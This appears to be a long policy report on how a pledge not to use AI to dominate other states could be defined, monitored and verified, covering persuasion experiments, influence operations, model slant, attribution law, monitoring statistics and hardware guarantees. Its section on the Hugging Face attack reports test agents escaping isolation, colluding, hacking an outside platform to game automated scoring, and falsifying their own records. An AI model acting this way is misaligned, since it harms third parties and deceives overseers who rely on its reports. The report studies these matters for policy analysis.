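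How much this matters depends partly on how well AI persuades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The researchers compared the group the AI tried to persuade with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

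The most persuasive standard model, a 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the best methods would move it by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Many were wrong, including almost 30 percent in the most persuasive conditions. But telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A pledge that forbade only deliberate lies would still allow most of this persuasion.

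Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before real elections and published them in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans chatted in 2024 with a model that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris supporters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. The shifts were around 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the American effect lasted a month. The conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

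AI is also more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with paid canvassers and with debaters who included four world champions. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The advantage disappeared when the models had to write as slowly and briefly as a person.

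The same team contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation, and in Lin's experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to covert influence. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

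Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

Part of the reason is that 40 percent of the people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. Those who did see it also changed their opinions much less than people in the open conversation. The covert group found the chatbot more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

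### From a conversation to a national result

The laboratory experiments show that an AI can change some opinions when a person gives it several minutes of attention. They cannot show how many people would give it that much attention outside a paid study, or how opinions change when rival campaigns respond.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. In a country with 10 million voters, a foreign state gets 2 percent of them to have a persuasive conversation. If one in twenty of those voters switches sides, 10,000 votes change and the gap between the two sides moves by 0.2 percentage points. If the conversations happen months before the vote and only a seventh of the effect survives, about 1,400 votes change and the gap moves by 0.03 points. Either shift would matter only in a very close contest.

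A determined state could probably influence opinion more than these experiments did. None of them used the strongest models now available, and Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained, changed only its instructions and did not train it to persuade. A state could also repeat its message for years, or time it for the last days of a campaign.

A lead in AI may, however, bring only a modest advantage in persuasion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training a model with ten times as much computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Choosing the most persuasive of several possible replies made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Weaker states could therefore influence the leading state's voters in much the same way.

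A pledge can treat an influence operation as a breach without proof that it changed a result. Milanovic counts a failed coup plot as coercion, and the same reasoning would cover a failed attempt to deceive an electorate. The experiments are mainly useful for judging how severe such an attempt is.

### A declared broadcaster and a network of false accounts

An openly state-run broadcaster is the clearest case of permitted influence, because viewers know who is speaking and can change the channel. AI might let it produce programmes in every language at almost no cost, but that alone would still leave its audience free to make their own decisions. The influence is no longer clearly permitted if the broadcaster knowingly airs a forgery, or if its government also blocks every other source.

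A network of AI-run accounts posing as citizens is closer to a breach. A recent Russian operation in Latin America used this kind of deception, although its operators relied on people as well as AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts behind the operation, which it called "Dark Clark". The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

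The Russian operators ran a fake research institute, the Social Research Center, through an invented person named Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what the institute published was the employees' own research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents, but mostly to write reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify.

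OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five of the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign's messages spread beyond the accounts that planted them. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. OpenAI put a campaign with apparent links to China in Category One because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. In the same October report, OpenAI described an Iranian operation that had placed almost 100 articles under false names.

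These figures measure how widely the content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Some of the evidence also comes from the operators, who had a reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up false stories.

The campaign's reach may not have come from AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more.

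If a state directed Dark Clark, the forged documents and false identities would support a charge of breach under the control model. It would be harder to show that the effect on Argentina or Bolivia was severe. A pledge against any covert deception of foreign voters would not require proof of a severe effect, but it would count even a failed Category One campaign as a breach.

### Exported models that favour their home state

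A widely used AI model may favour its developer's country without anyone running an influence campaign. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) made seven models choose sides in disputes between 28 pairs of countries, before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a model answers. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted towards their developer's country or region.

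Other tests give more mixed results. *PowerBench* (2026) found that the biases of 24 models in US–China disputes did not depend on the developer's country. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had models vote on past United Nations resolutions. On those that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported, OpenAI's GPT-5 voted in favour 96 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek only 36 percent, so a model's answers can evidently differ from its home government's position.

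A government can also influence models it doesn't make. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found text from China's state-coordinated media in public training data. They then trained an American model on such text. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, almost 80 percent of the time the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Across 37 countries, commercial models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

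China is the best-documented case of a deliberate policy. In *Guided Intelligence*, a report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Colville, Yang and colleagues describe "information guidance", the Communist Party's policy of steering public opinion by choosing what people are told as well as by censoring. They tested models from ten companies that had built or adapted Chinese models and found this guidance in all of them. Developers who build on such a model often don't have to disclose it, so users may not know where the answers come from.

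The slant varies by language. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. CAISI belongs to a rival government, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny, but these results suggest that foreign users often see less of the slant.

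A slant in a model's answers is therefore poor evidence of a breach on its own. It can come from training data, a developer's habits or another country's propaganda, and customers who know about it can use a different model. The case for a breach is much stronger if a government secretly orders a company to change a model's answers about a foreign referendum. The government would be deceiving people who came to the model for help, much as the leading state could deceive the finance ministry that relied on its advice.

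Such an order could be simple to carry out. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Those claims were too blatant to miss, but a subtler change might go unnoticed for longer. A government could also have its models refuse to argue for one side of a foreign dispute. If that side had no comparable AI, the refusal would give its opponents an advantage even if the models said nothing false.

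### Personalised persuasion aimed at one parliament's voters

In the last test case, the AI-leading state wants a foreign parliament to reject a trade law. Its agents write to voters in the twenty closest districts, using what they know about each person's job, worries and politics.

Personalisation may be the least important part of this plan. In the 2025 experiments, it added only 0.43 points on average. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than general ones. The tailoring used fairly simple information, such as age, party and stated opinions, so an assistant with years of information about someone might do better.

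The choice of districts matters more. A few thousand votes barely change a national total but can decide several close seats, and those seats can decide who governs. A small average effect therefore does not prove that targeted persuasion is harmless.

If the agents declared whom they worked for, many countries would still object, and some ban foreign spending on elections. But voters could take the source into account, so it would be hard to say their country had lost control of the decision. If the agents posed as neighbours, the state would be deceiving voters about a choice within their country's reserved domain. That is the strongest case for a breach short of interfering with the vote itself, even if every argument the agents made were true.

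### Restricting content or conduct

Governments disagree about whether to restrict harmful content or only covert conduct. In 2011 China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct at the United Nations under which countries would help curb information that undermined one another's political and social stability. This rule would restrict content and could cover an accurate report on corruption. In 2023 China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, a position that could also cover such a report, depending on who decides what counts as manipulation.

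American law puts more weight on conduct. It generally allows people to spread foreign propaganda but requires foreign governments' agents to register. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics without revealing the true identity or intentions of those behind them.

European governments combine the two approaches. The EU banned broadcasts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, although viewers knew who owned them. Latvia's media regulator has restricted access to websites linked to Russian state media, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, cites the regulator's decisions in explaining how the model's training data was filtered.

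Allies can disagree about when influence becomes domination. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. Two months later the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised the decision, saying that a democracy was not very strong to begin with if foreign advertising could destroy it.

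If the pledge restricted content, it could cover a state broadcaster that set off a riot by lying openly. But the signatories would have to agree on which statements were harmful. China could call American reporting on Hong Kong a breach, and the United States could say the same of Chinese reporting on American elections. Both could also cite the pledge to justify censorship at home. Accusations of a breach would then be as uninformative as they are under a vague pledge.

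If a pledge restricted only covert conduct, governments would judge a breach by who was speaking and whether they had hidden their identity. Rival governments could agree on that without agreeing about politics, though they would still need evidence linking the accounts to a state. Such a pledge would let the state leading in AI flood another country with open propaganda, however misleading. It would also favour states with popular media and many foreign admirers, since they have less need to hide their role. China might see that as an American advantage written into the rules, and could reasonably ask for something in return.

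## Whether other states could detect a breach

A pledge against covert manipulation of foreign voters would work only if somebody could link false accounts to a government. Other definitions of a breach also depend on evidence. Gathering that evidence is monitoring, and the judgement that observers draw from it is verification. A government that suspects a breach has five questions to answer:

1. Did the act occur?
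2. Who carried it out?
3. Is a state answerable for it?
4. What was its purpose?
5. What would have happened otherwise?

Attribution means establishing who carried out the act and whether a state is answerable for it. The table shows how hard each is to establish for the four kinds of conduct.

| | Economic pressure | Access conditions | Cyber operations | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the act occur? | Easy, except for veiled threats | Easy for a cut-off, hard for secretly worse answers | Easy for a blackout, hard for dormant access | Easy for broadcasts, hard for false accounts |
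| Who carried it out? | Usually easy | Easy, because the customer knows the supplier | Often hard | Hard if the source is hidden |
| Is a state answerable? | Easy for tariffs, harder for informal boycotts | Easy for a published order, hard for a private request | Hard if the hackers are contractors or volunteers | Hard if a front organisation does the work |
| What was its purpose? | Easy if there is a demand | Hard, because security and leverage overlap | Hard, because spying and preparing an attack look alike | Often clear from the content |
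| What would have happened otherwise? | Hard | Depends on other suppliers | Easy for a blackout, hard for a failed AI training run | Very hard |

Economic pressure is the easiest to detect because most of it happens in the open. Importers pay a tariff on every shipment, and a government that wants a concession has to let the target know. Informal retaliation, such as China's against Lithuania, is harder to prove because the government publishes no official measure. Customers might not notice slightly worse answers from a hosted AI model unless they could compare them with the answers other customers get.

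The last question is whether the conduct caused the harm. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, where the harm would not have occurred "but for" the conduct, from legal causation, where the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A blackout that starts when hackers open a grid's circuit breakers meets both tests. Factual causation would be harder to show if France dropped its digital tax after a tariff threat, because its government might have been planning to drop the tax anyway.

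Observers who count failed attempts as coercion, as Milanovic does, can leave that question open. But to judge how severe the pressure was, they have to compare the target's position with what it would have been without that pressure.

### Evidence for an accusation

Showing that a government has broken a promise takes more than finding the computers behind an operation. A Chatham House (2026) study of the hackers Russia uses as proxies separates the technical, political and legal steps in attributing an attack. Investigators first examine the malware, the servers and the attackers' habits, any of which the attackers may have faked to implicate someone else. A government may then publicly accuse another. In 2024, for example, Germany linked Russia-connected groups to a hack of its air traffic control and to an information operation aimed at elections. To hold a state legally responsible,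 the accuser must also show that the conduct counts as the state's own and that it violated international law.

According to Chatham House, no state making a public accusation of this kind has explicitly said that the act violated international law. Some states fear retribution, some lack the evidence, and some want to keep the law unclear so that they can run similar operations. Governments would be reluctant to allege a breach of a non-domination pledge for the same reasons, so a lack of formal complaints would not show that the leading state was keeping its word.

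*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) brings together two Chinese and two European lawyers, who agree that the accusing state should normally produce the evidence. They also agree that a state does not legally have to prove its innocence just because an attack came from its territory. They report a prevailing view that the more severe the response a state plans, the stronger its proof should be. No government that has published its legal position says the law requires an accuser to disclose its evidence, although Russia has said that states should not blame others publicly without technical proof.

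The two teams disagree about evidence that a state obtains illegally, for example by hacking the suspect. The Chinese lawyers say a state should not base a public accusation on it. The Europeans say a state may rely on it if the accusation is correct, but must answer separately for how it got the evidence.

This disagreement could determine whether a rival can enforce the pledge. If the state leading in AI ordered its companies to give a foreign ministry worse answers, the best proof might be a message on that state's network. A rival that accepted the Chinese team's view could know about the breach and still be unable to make a proper accusation.

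### When a state answers for a company

Because private companies build the leading American AI systems, observers need to know when a company's act is also the state's. The usual tests come from the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the United Nations' International Law Commission drafted. They apply to breaches of international law, so a purely political pledge would have to borrow them. Four of them matter most here:

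- *State organs (Article 4).* A state answers for its own bodies, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies. A private company counts as one only if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy.
- *Delegated authority (Article 5).* A state answers for a company that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, if the company is acting in that role at the time. A security firm with a contract for national cyber defence could qualify.
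- *Instructions, direction or control (Article 8).* A state answers for a company that carries out an operation on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- *Adoption (Article 11).* A state answers for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Approving of the conduct or benefiting from it is not enough.

Courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", which Chen and colleagues describe as control over the specific operation from start to finish, including the power to make it fail. A state would have such control if it secretly hired a software company to put malicious code in a popular program, supervised the work and made sure the program reached its targets. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups,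 under which a state is responsible if it supports a group and helps plan its activities. Most courts and scholars still use the stricter test.

Under the stricter test, a government is not responsible for what hackers do just because it funds, equips or tolerates them. The AI-leading state could therefore pay for a company's data centres, let it attack foreign competitors and still deny responsibility.

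The category also matters when AI agents do more than anyone asked. Under Article 7, a state is still responsible for its organs, and for companies with delegated authority, when they exceed their orders in an official role. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who disables another country's power grid without permission. But if a company is only following a state's instructions and goes beyond them, the state is generally not responsible for the excess. If a contractor's agents shut down a hospital while searching for a criminal's server, the state's responsibility could depend on whether the law had given the contractor public authority or the government had only given it a task.

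This could matter in the United States, where the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of August 12, orders a programme in which vetted American companies will spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computers. Federal officials must approve each operation in writing, and a company must stop and report if it finds it has exceeded the approved limits. Because officials would have that much control, the United States would probably be responsible for approved operations under Article 8, and perhaps under Article 5. Foreigners may struggle to establish what officials approved, because part of the procedure is in a classified annex.

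The White House also tells officials to assume that a foreign group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows that it belongs to the government or works wholly under its direction. A group that takes only some of its orders from a foreign government could be a target. Washington would call the operation law enforcement, but the other government might see it as an attack on its own agents. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents, and says the administration is likely to be open to using them.

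A state can also be at fault for failing to restrain a company, even if the company's act does not count as the state's own. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Chatham House reports that most states with published positions on cyber law consider this duty binding, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not regard it as customary law. The United States, which currently leads in AI, therefore rejects the legal duty that would most easily apply if it failed to control a company.

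### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No government had ordered the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. Five days later, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks.

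OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received accidentally impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

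The five questions have different answers in this case. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, but learned who was responsible only when OpenAI came forward. The United States was probably not legally responsible under any of the four Articles, because OpenAI was running its own test and no official had directed the attack. The agents' purpose was not OpenAI's, since the company had tried to contain them. Without the agents, this intrusion would not have happened.

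An outsider could easily have reached the wrong answers. If the agents had broken into a Chinese electricity company during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have had several days of evidence that a sophisticated AI system was inside its grid. If OpenAI had then said the attack was an accident, officials who regard American AI companies as part of American power might not have believed it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when a few people run very large numbers of agents.

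Even inside OpenAI, the evidence was incomplete. The researchers had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had thought and done, but the records were so long that AI agents, which were often unreliable, had to do much of the reading. The attacking agents had also looked for ways to falsify their records. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the records it checked. Foreign inspectors would probably get less access and would have more reason to suspect that a company had staged what it showed them.

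A country investigating the AI-leading state might also have trouble analyzing its evidence. When Hugging Face sent its own evidence to leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. A country with access only to the leading state's hosted models might have to ask that state's companies for help and show them its evidence.

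### How often an alarm would be right

Monitors can also report breaches that never happened. Suppose the AI-leading state breaks its pledge in 5 percent of quarters. A monitoring body has a 60 percent chance of detecting a breach, and in a quarter without one it raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but a monitor of covert conduct could well do worse. Over 1,000 quarters, the average results would be:

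| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No breach | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24 percent, are correct. The monitor is much more likely to raise an alarm when there is a breach than when there is not, but quarters without a breach are so common that they produce most of the alarms. A quarter without an alarm lowers the chance of a breach from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent.

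A second source helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it has the same rates of detection and false alarms. The table compares three rules for deciding when to accuse the leading state.

| When to accuse | Share of breaches caught | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| When the only source raises an alarm | 60% | 24% |
| When both sources raise an alarm | 36% | 65% |
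| When at least one of two sources raises an alarm | 84% | 19% |

If observers accuse a state only when both sources indicate a breach, their accusations are far more reliable, but they miss nearly two-thirds of breaches. If they accuse when either source indicates one, they catch most breaches, but most of their accusations are wrong. A government considering military action would want both sources, while one deciding whether to check its own networks should act on either.

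Reports from two governments may not be independent, because both may rely on the same security company or one intelligence service may have passed its suspicion to the other. If the second source repeated half of the first one's false alarms, an accusation based on both would be right only about 27 percent of the time. Records from a victim's computers and testimony from an official in the accused state would be a better pair, since they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

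### The trade-off between openness and security

Inspections inside the AI-leading state would reduce these errors, but they could also help its enemies. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991, where inspections that could uncover hidden weapons could also help Iraq's enemies plan an attack.

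Inspections can reveal secrets that a state wants to protect, and stocks of undisclosed software flaws are an extreme example. Suppose the leading state promises not to keep any flaws that affect hospital systems. To check this, inspectors would need to read the list of flaws it holds, and could then use or repair every one of them. A visit to a data centre creates a milder form of the problem, because an inspector who learns how the site trains its models and cools its chips also learns what to copy or sabotage.

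In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspections must be more intrusive when outsiders cannot easily distinguish military from civilian uses, and they expose more secrets when the technology is used throughout a state's armed forces and economy. Agreement is hardest when both are true, as they are for AI. A long-range missile has an obvious purpose and inspectors can count it in its silo, whereas the same AI model can write tax software and search for flaws in a foreign power grid.

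The trade-off is less severe for a pledge about conduct towards other states, because much of the evidence is in the victim's territory. A country can record tariffs on its exports, the date its AI service stopped and intrusions into its power grid without inspecting the leader. It may still be reluctant to share what it finds, because proof of an intrusion also reveals where its defences failed. Checking a pledge about what the leader builds or possesses would require far more access to the leader's facilities.

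### Hidden systems and hardware guarantees

Inspectors can check a data centre that a state has declared, but they cannot prove that the state has no others. The AI-leading state could let inspectors into every declared site and run its most dangerous system somewhere else. The chance that other states would find the hidden system depends largely on its size.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose tracking AI chips from the factory and adding a second processor to each one, in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could issue statements that other states could verify about what the chip had done, and could also stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. Inspectors would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and examine them closely for tampering. If a factory got 1,000 compromised devices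 past the other checks, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. By the same calculation, the chance is over 99 percent for 5,000 devices but less than 10 percent for 100.

Sampling is therefore better suited to catching a large secret training project than a small team that misuses an existing model. Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised chips could be enough to modify a model illegally, and one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. States would also have to track chips that companies made before the safeguards existed.

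If used honestly, the hardware could ease the trade-off between openness and security by certifying one fact about a computation while keeping the rest secret. For instance, it could confirm, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing power. Such a limit would help preserve a balance of power, but the leading state would have to give up part of its lead.

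The leader would probably prefer to promise that its AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty, which is closer to a non-domination pledge but much harder to certify. Aarne and Petrie write that proving a state is not developing anything that could undermine nuclear deterrents might eventually require monitoring its entire research system. A chip can measure a computation, but misuse often depends on what people do with the results. A chip might not even be able to detect that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. It would have similar trouble distinguishing a political message meant for a declared broadcaster from one meant for a false account.

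The hardware seems most useful for promises about access. The leader could share a model on sealed chips that let another state use it privately, but not copy it or remove its safeguards. The leader could also set up the chips so that the model could not be taken back. The other state would then not need to monitor whether the leader intended to withdraw that model.

The same hardware could also help one bloc dominate the other. If one bloc designed the processor, a hidden flaw in its licensing system might let that bloc restrict the other's chips. Governments have some reason to worry, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc supply its own processor, and that the device lock if the two processors disagree. They describe several of their proposals as speculative. Rivals would also need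 to agree on a trusted design long before they depended on it.

### Whether monitoring would miss the acts that matter

These limits suggest an objection to the whole idea of a pledge, which is that a workable definition would cover only acts observers can agree took place, such as a tariff or an ultimatum. Rivals are more afraid of secret access to their power grids, a disabled nuclear deterrent, or a steady growth in the leader's power that eventually leaves them no choice. Such a pledge could earn the leader a reputation for restraint while the leader prepared to dominate everyone.

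Structural power is not especially hard to see, although the objection treats it and covert acts as one problem. A government can count the ministries that rely on foreign AI and the chips in its own data centres, and estimate how many months it would need to replace a supplier. But it has no agreed point at which dependence becomes a breach. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* partly address this in Article 15, under which a series of acts can be wrongful as a whole. The breach occurs when the latest act completes the series, and is then dated back to the first. However, the series must already have been defined as wrongful, and a state that outgrows its neighbours may never commit such a series.

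The objection is stronger for covert acts, though less so for extortion. A government that uses secret access to another state's power grid to demand a change of policy partly reveals that access, and the target can then search its networks and show other states what it finds.

A state that takes control without making a demand does not need to reveal itself. If it disabled a rival's missiles, the rival might find out too late to respond, so relying on a pledge for protection against this would be unwise. A nuclear state would still have to test its own launch systems and keep some of them off any network an intruder could reach.

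### What partial monitoring could deter

Monitoring that misses many breaches can still make breaking the pledge worse for the leader than keeping it. Suppose a breach would gain the leader $10 billion, and other states would impose penalties worth $30 billion whenever their monitor raised an alarm. With the rates in the earlier example, a leader that breaks the pledge expects $18 billion in penalties, for a net loss of $8 billion. A leader that keeps the pledge expects to lose $3 billion to false alarms. Keeping the pledge is therefore better by $5 billion, even though the monitor misses 40 percent of breaches.

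If the monitor caught only 30 percent of breaches, breaking the pledge would become profitable again. Breaking it would also be the better option if detection stayed at 60 percent but false alarms rose to 40 percent, because the leader would then expect to lose $12 billion by keeping the pledge and only $8 billion by breaking it. Rivals who make careless accusations therefore weaken their own deterrent, since a state that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to keep its pledge.

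Monitoring also makes breaches harder to carry out, even when it doesn't detect them. A government that must hide an operation can involve fewer people and use fewer chips, and it has to worry that one of those people will talk. The 2015 commitment on commercial hacking suggests that outsiders can learn something even from partial monitoring, since a private company measured a fall in break-ins, though it could not determine the cause.

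The calculation assumes that other states can still impose the penalty. Patell and Guest call a public vow a way of "tying hands", because a government that breaks it faces an added penalty. Once the leader had a decisive strategic advantage, its gains from a breach could exceed any penalty, so years without an alarm would not rule out an aggressive state that was waiting for that advantage. Partial monitoring is therefore most useful early, while the leader still needs other countries' markets and cooperation.

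Imperfect monitoring could also make states modestly more confident, which Patell and Guest think may be enough to avert a war. But a false alarm could make war more likely if the rival treated it as proof. When an alarm is right only a quarter of the time, the sensible response is to ask the accused government for an explanation and look for a second source. Governments could ask through the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. Asking early about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might help officials find the company responsible before the other government retaliated against the wrong party.

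## How a workable definition of breach could be written

Before governments can impose a penalty, or even ask for an explanation, they need a shared test of what breaks the pledge. Drafters could write that test in four ways:

- *A general standard* forbids a type of conduct, such as using AI to coerce another state, and leaves someone to apply it case by case.
- *A list* names the forbidden acts, such as keeping secret access to another state's hospital systems.
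- *A threshold of effect* forbids any act that does more than a stated amount of harm, such as leaving another state's public services without the AI they run on for more than 30 days in a calendar year.
- *A duty of procedure* does not forbid anything. It requires a state to give notice of certain acts, consult the states they affect and answer questions.

### Four designs compared

| Design | Coverage | Ease of evasion | False accusations | Observability |
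|---|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Widest, including methods nobody has invented | Hard to avoid by changing methods, but easy to dispute afterwards | Many | Poor, because observers must judge purpose and severity |
| List | Only the named acts | Easy, with an act that is not on the list | Few | Good for open acts, poor for secret ones |
| Threshold of effect | Any method, but only above the limit | Easy, by staying just under the limit | Some, because accidents can cross it | Good for the harm, poor for its cause |
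| Duty of procedure | Only acts that a state must report | Easy, with late or empty answers | Few | Good for open acts, because the other state knows whether it got an answer |

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between a rule and a standard partly as a question of cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone must decide in advance what it forbids. A standard costs more to use, because people must work out what it means before they act, and an adjudicator must do so afterwards. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply whether it allows what they plan to do.

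A vague standard would work especially badly in a non-domination pledge because there may be no adjudicator, which would leave each government to apply the standard for itself, as Washington and Moscow did over Angola. A list of specific breaches is therefore better for conduct that drafters can foresee, such as intrusions into power grids. The main argument for vague wording is that it covers conduct nobody foresaw, so it justifies a standard only for that conduct.

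Thresholds are less precise than they look. Under the 30-day limit above, a leader could cut off a country's AI for the last 29 days of December and the first 29 days of January, 58 days in a row, without crossing the limit in either year. Counting over any 12 months would close this gap, but the leader could still impose a shorter cut whenever it wanted a concession. A technical fault that took 40 days to repair, however, would count as a breach. A measure of harm is therefore more useful as evidence of severity than as the whole definition.

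States often neglect procedural duties. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must file a report on subsidies every two years, but the only penalty for not filing in 2025 was public embarrassment. The United States' paper *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) cites British figures showing that 113 members, more than two-thirds of the total, had not filed that year's report by the responsible committee's last meeting of 2025. The US government supports treating measures more favorably if a member has reported them, after giving members that failed to report a chance to correct the omission.

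A pledge could likewise let a state cite security only if it gave notice and reasons. States might comply with this duty better than they do with subsidy reporting, because cutting off another country's AI is rare and the affected country would notice if no explanation arrived. But the duty would do nothing about secret operations, since a state hiding an intrusion will not announce it.

### An illustrative clause

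A text can combine these designs so that each covers some of the others' gaps. The following clause is invented:

A workable definition could prohibit a party from using AI, or its control over access to AI, to take from another state a choice that international law leaves that state free to make. Three acts would always be breaches, whether committed by the party or by anyone acting on its instructions. The first is withholding, or threatening to withhold, AI on which another state's public services depend in order to obtain a concession that would not make the AI safer. The second is maintaining secret access to the systems that control another state's power, water, hospitals or nuclear forces. The third is secretly posing as another state's citizens to influence a vote there. Any other deliberate use of AI, or of control over access to it, would be a breach if it took such a choice away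 and its effects were severe, considering how many people it affected, how long it lasted and how quickly the other state could replace what it lost. A party that restricted access to AI on which another state's public services depend would have to give 30 days' notice, state its reasons and say what would end the restriction, though in an emergency it could act first and do this within three days. It would also have to consult the other state and answer its questions within 14 days.

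The clause leaves out ordinary tariffs, even though AI could make the leading state rich enough to use them more heavily. Drafters who wanted to cover economic pressure would have to add it and then deal with the disputes over baselines that tariffs cause. The clause also does not treat becoming powerful as a breach, so it follows the coercion reading of the pledge.

### A suspension during a trade dispute

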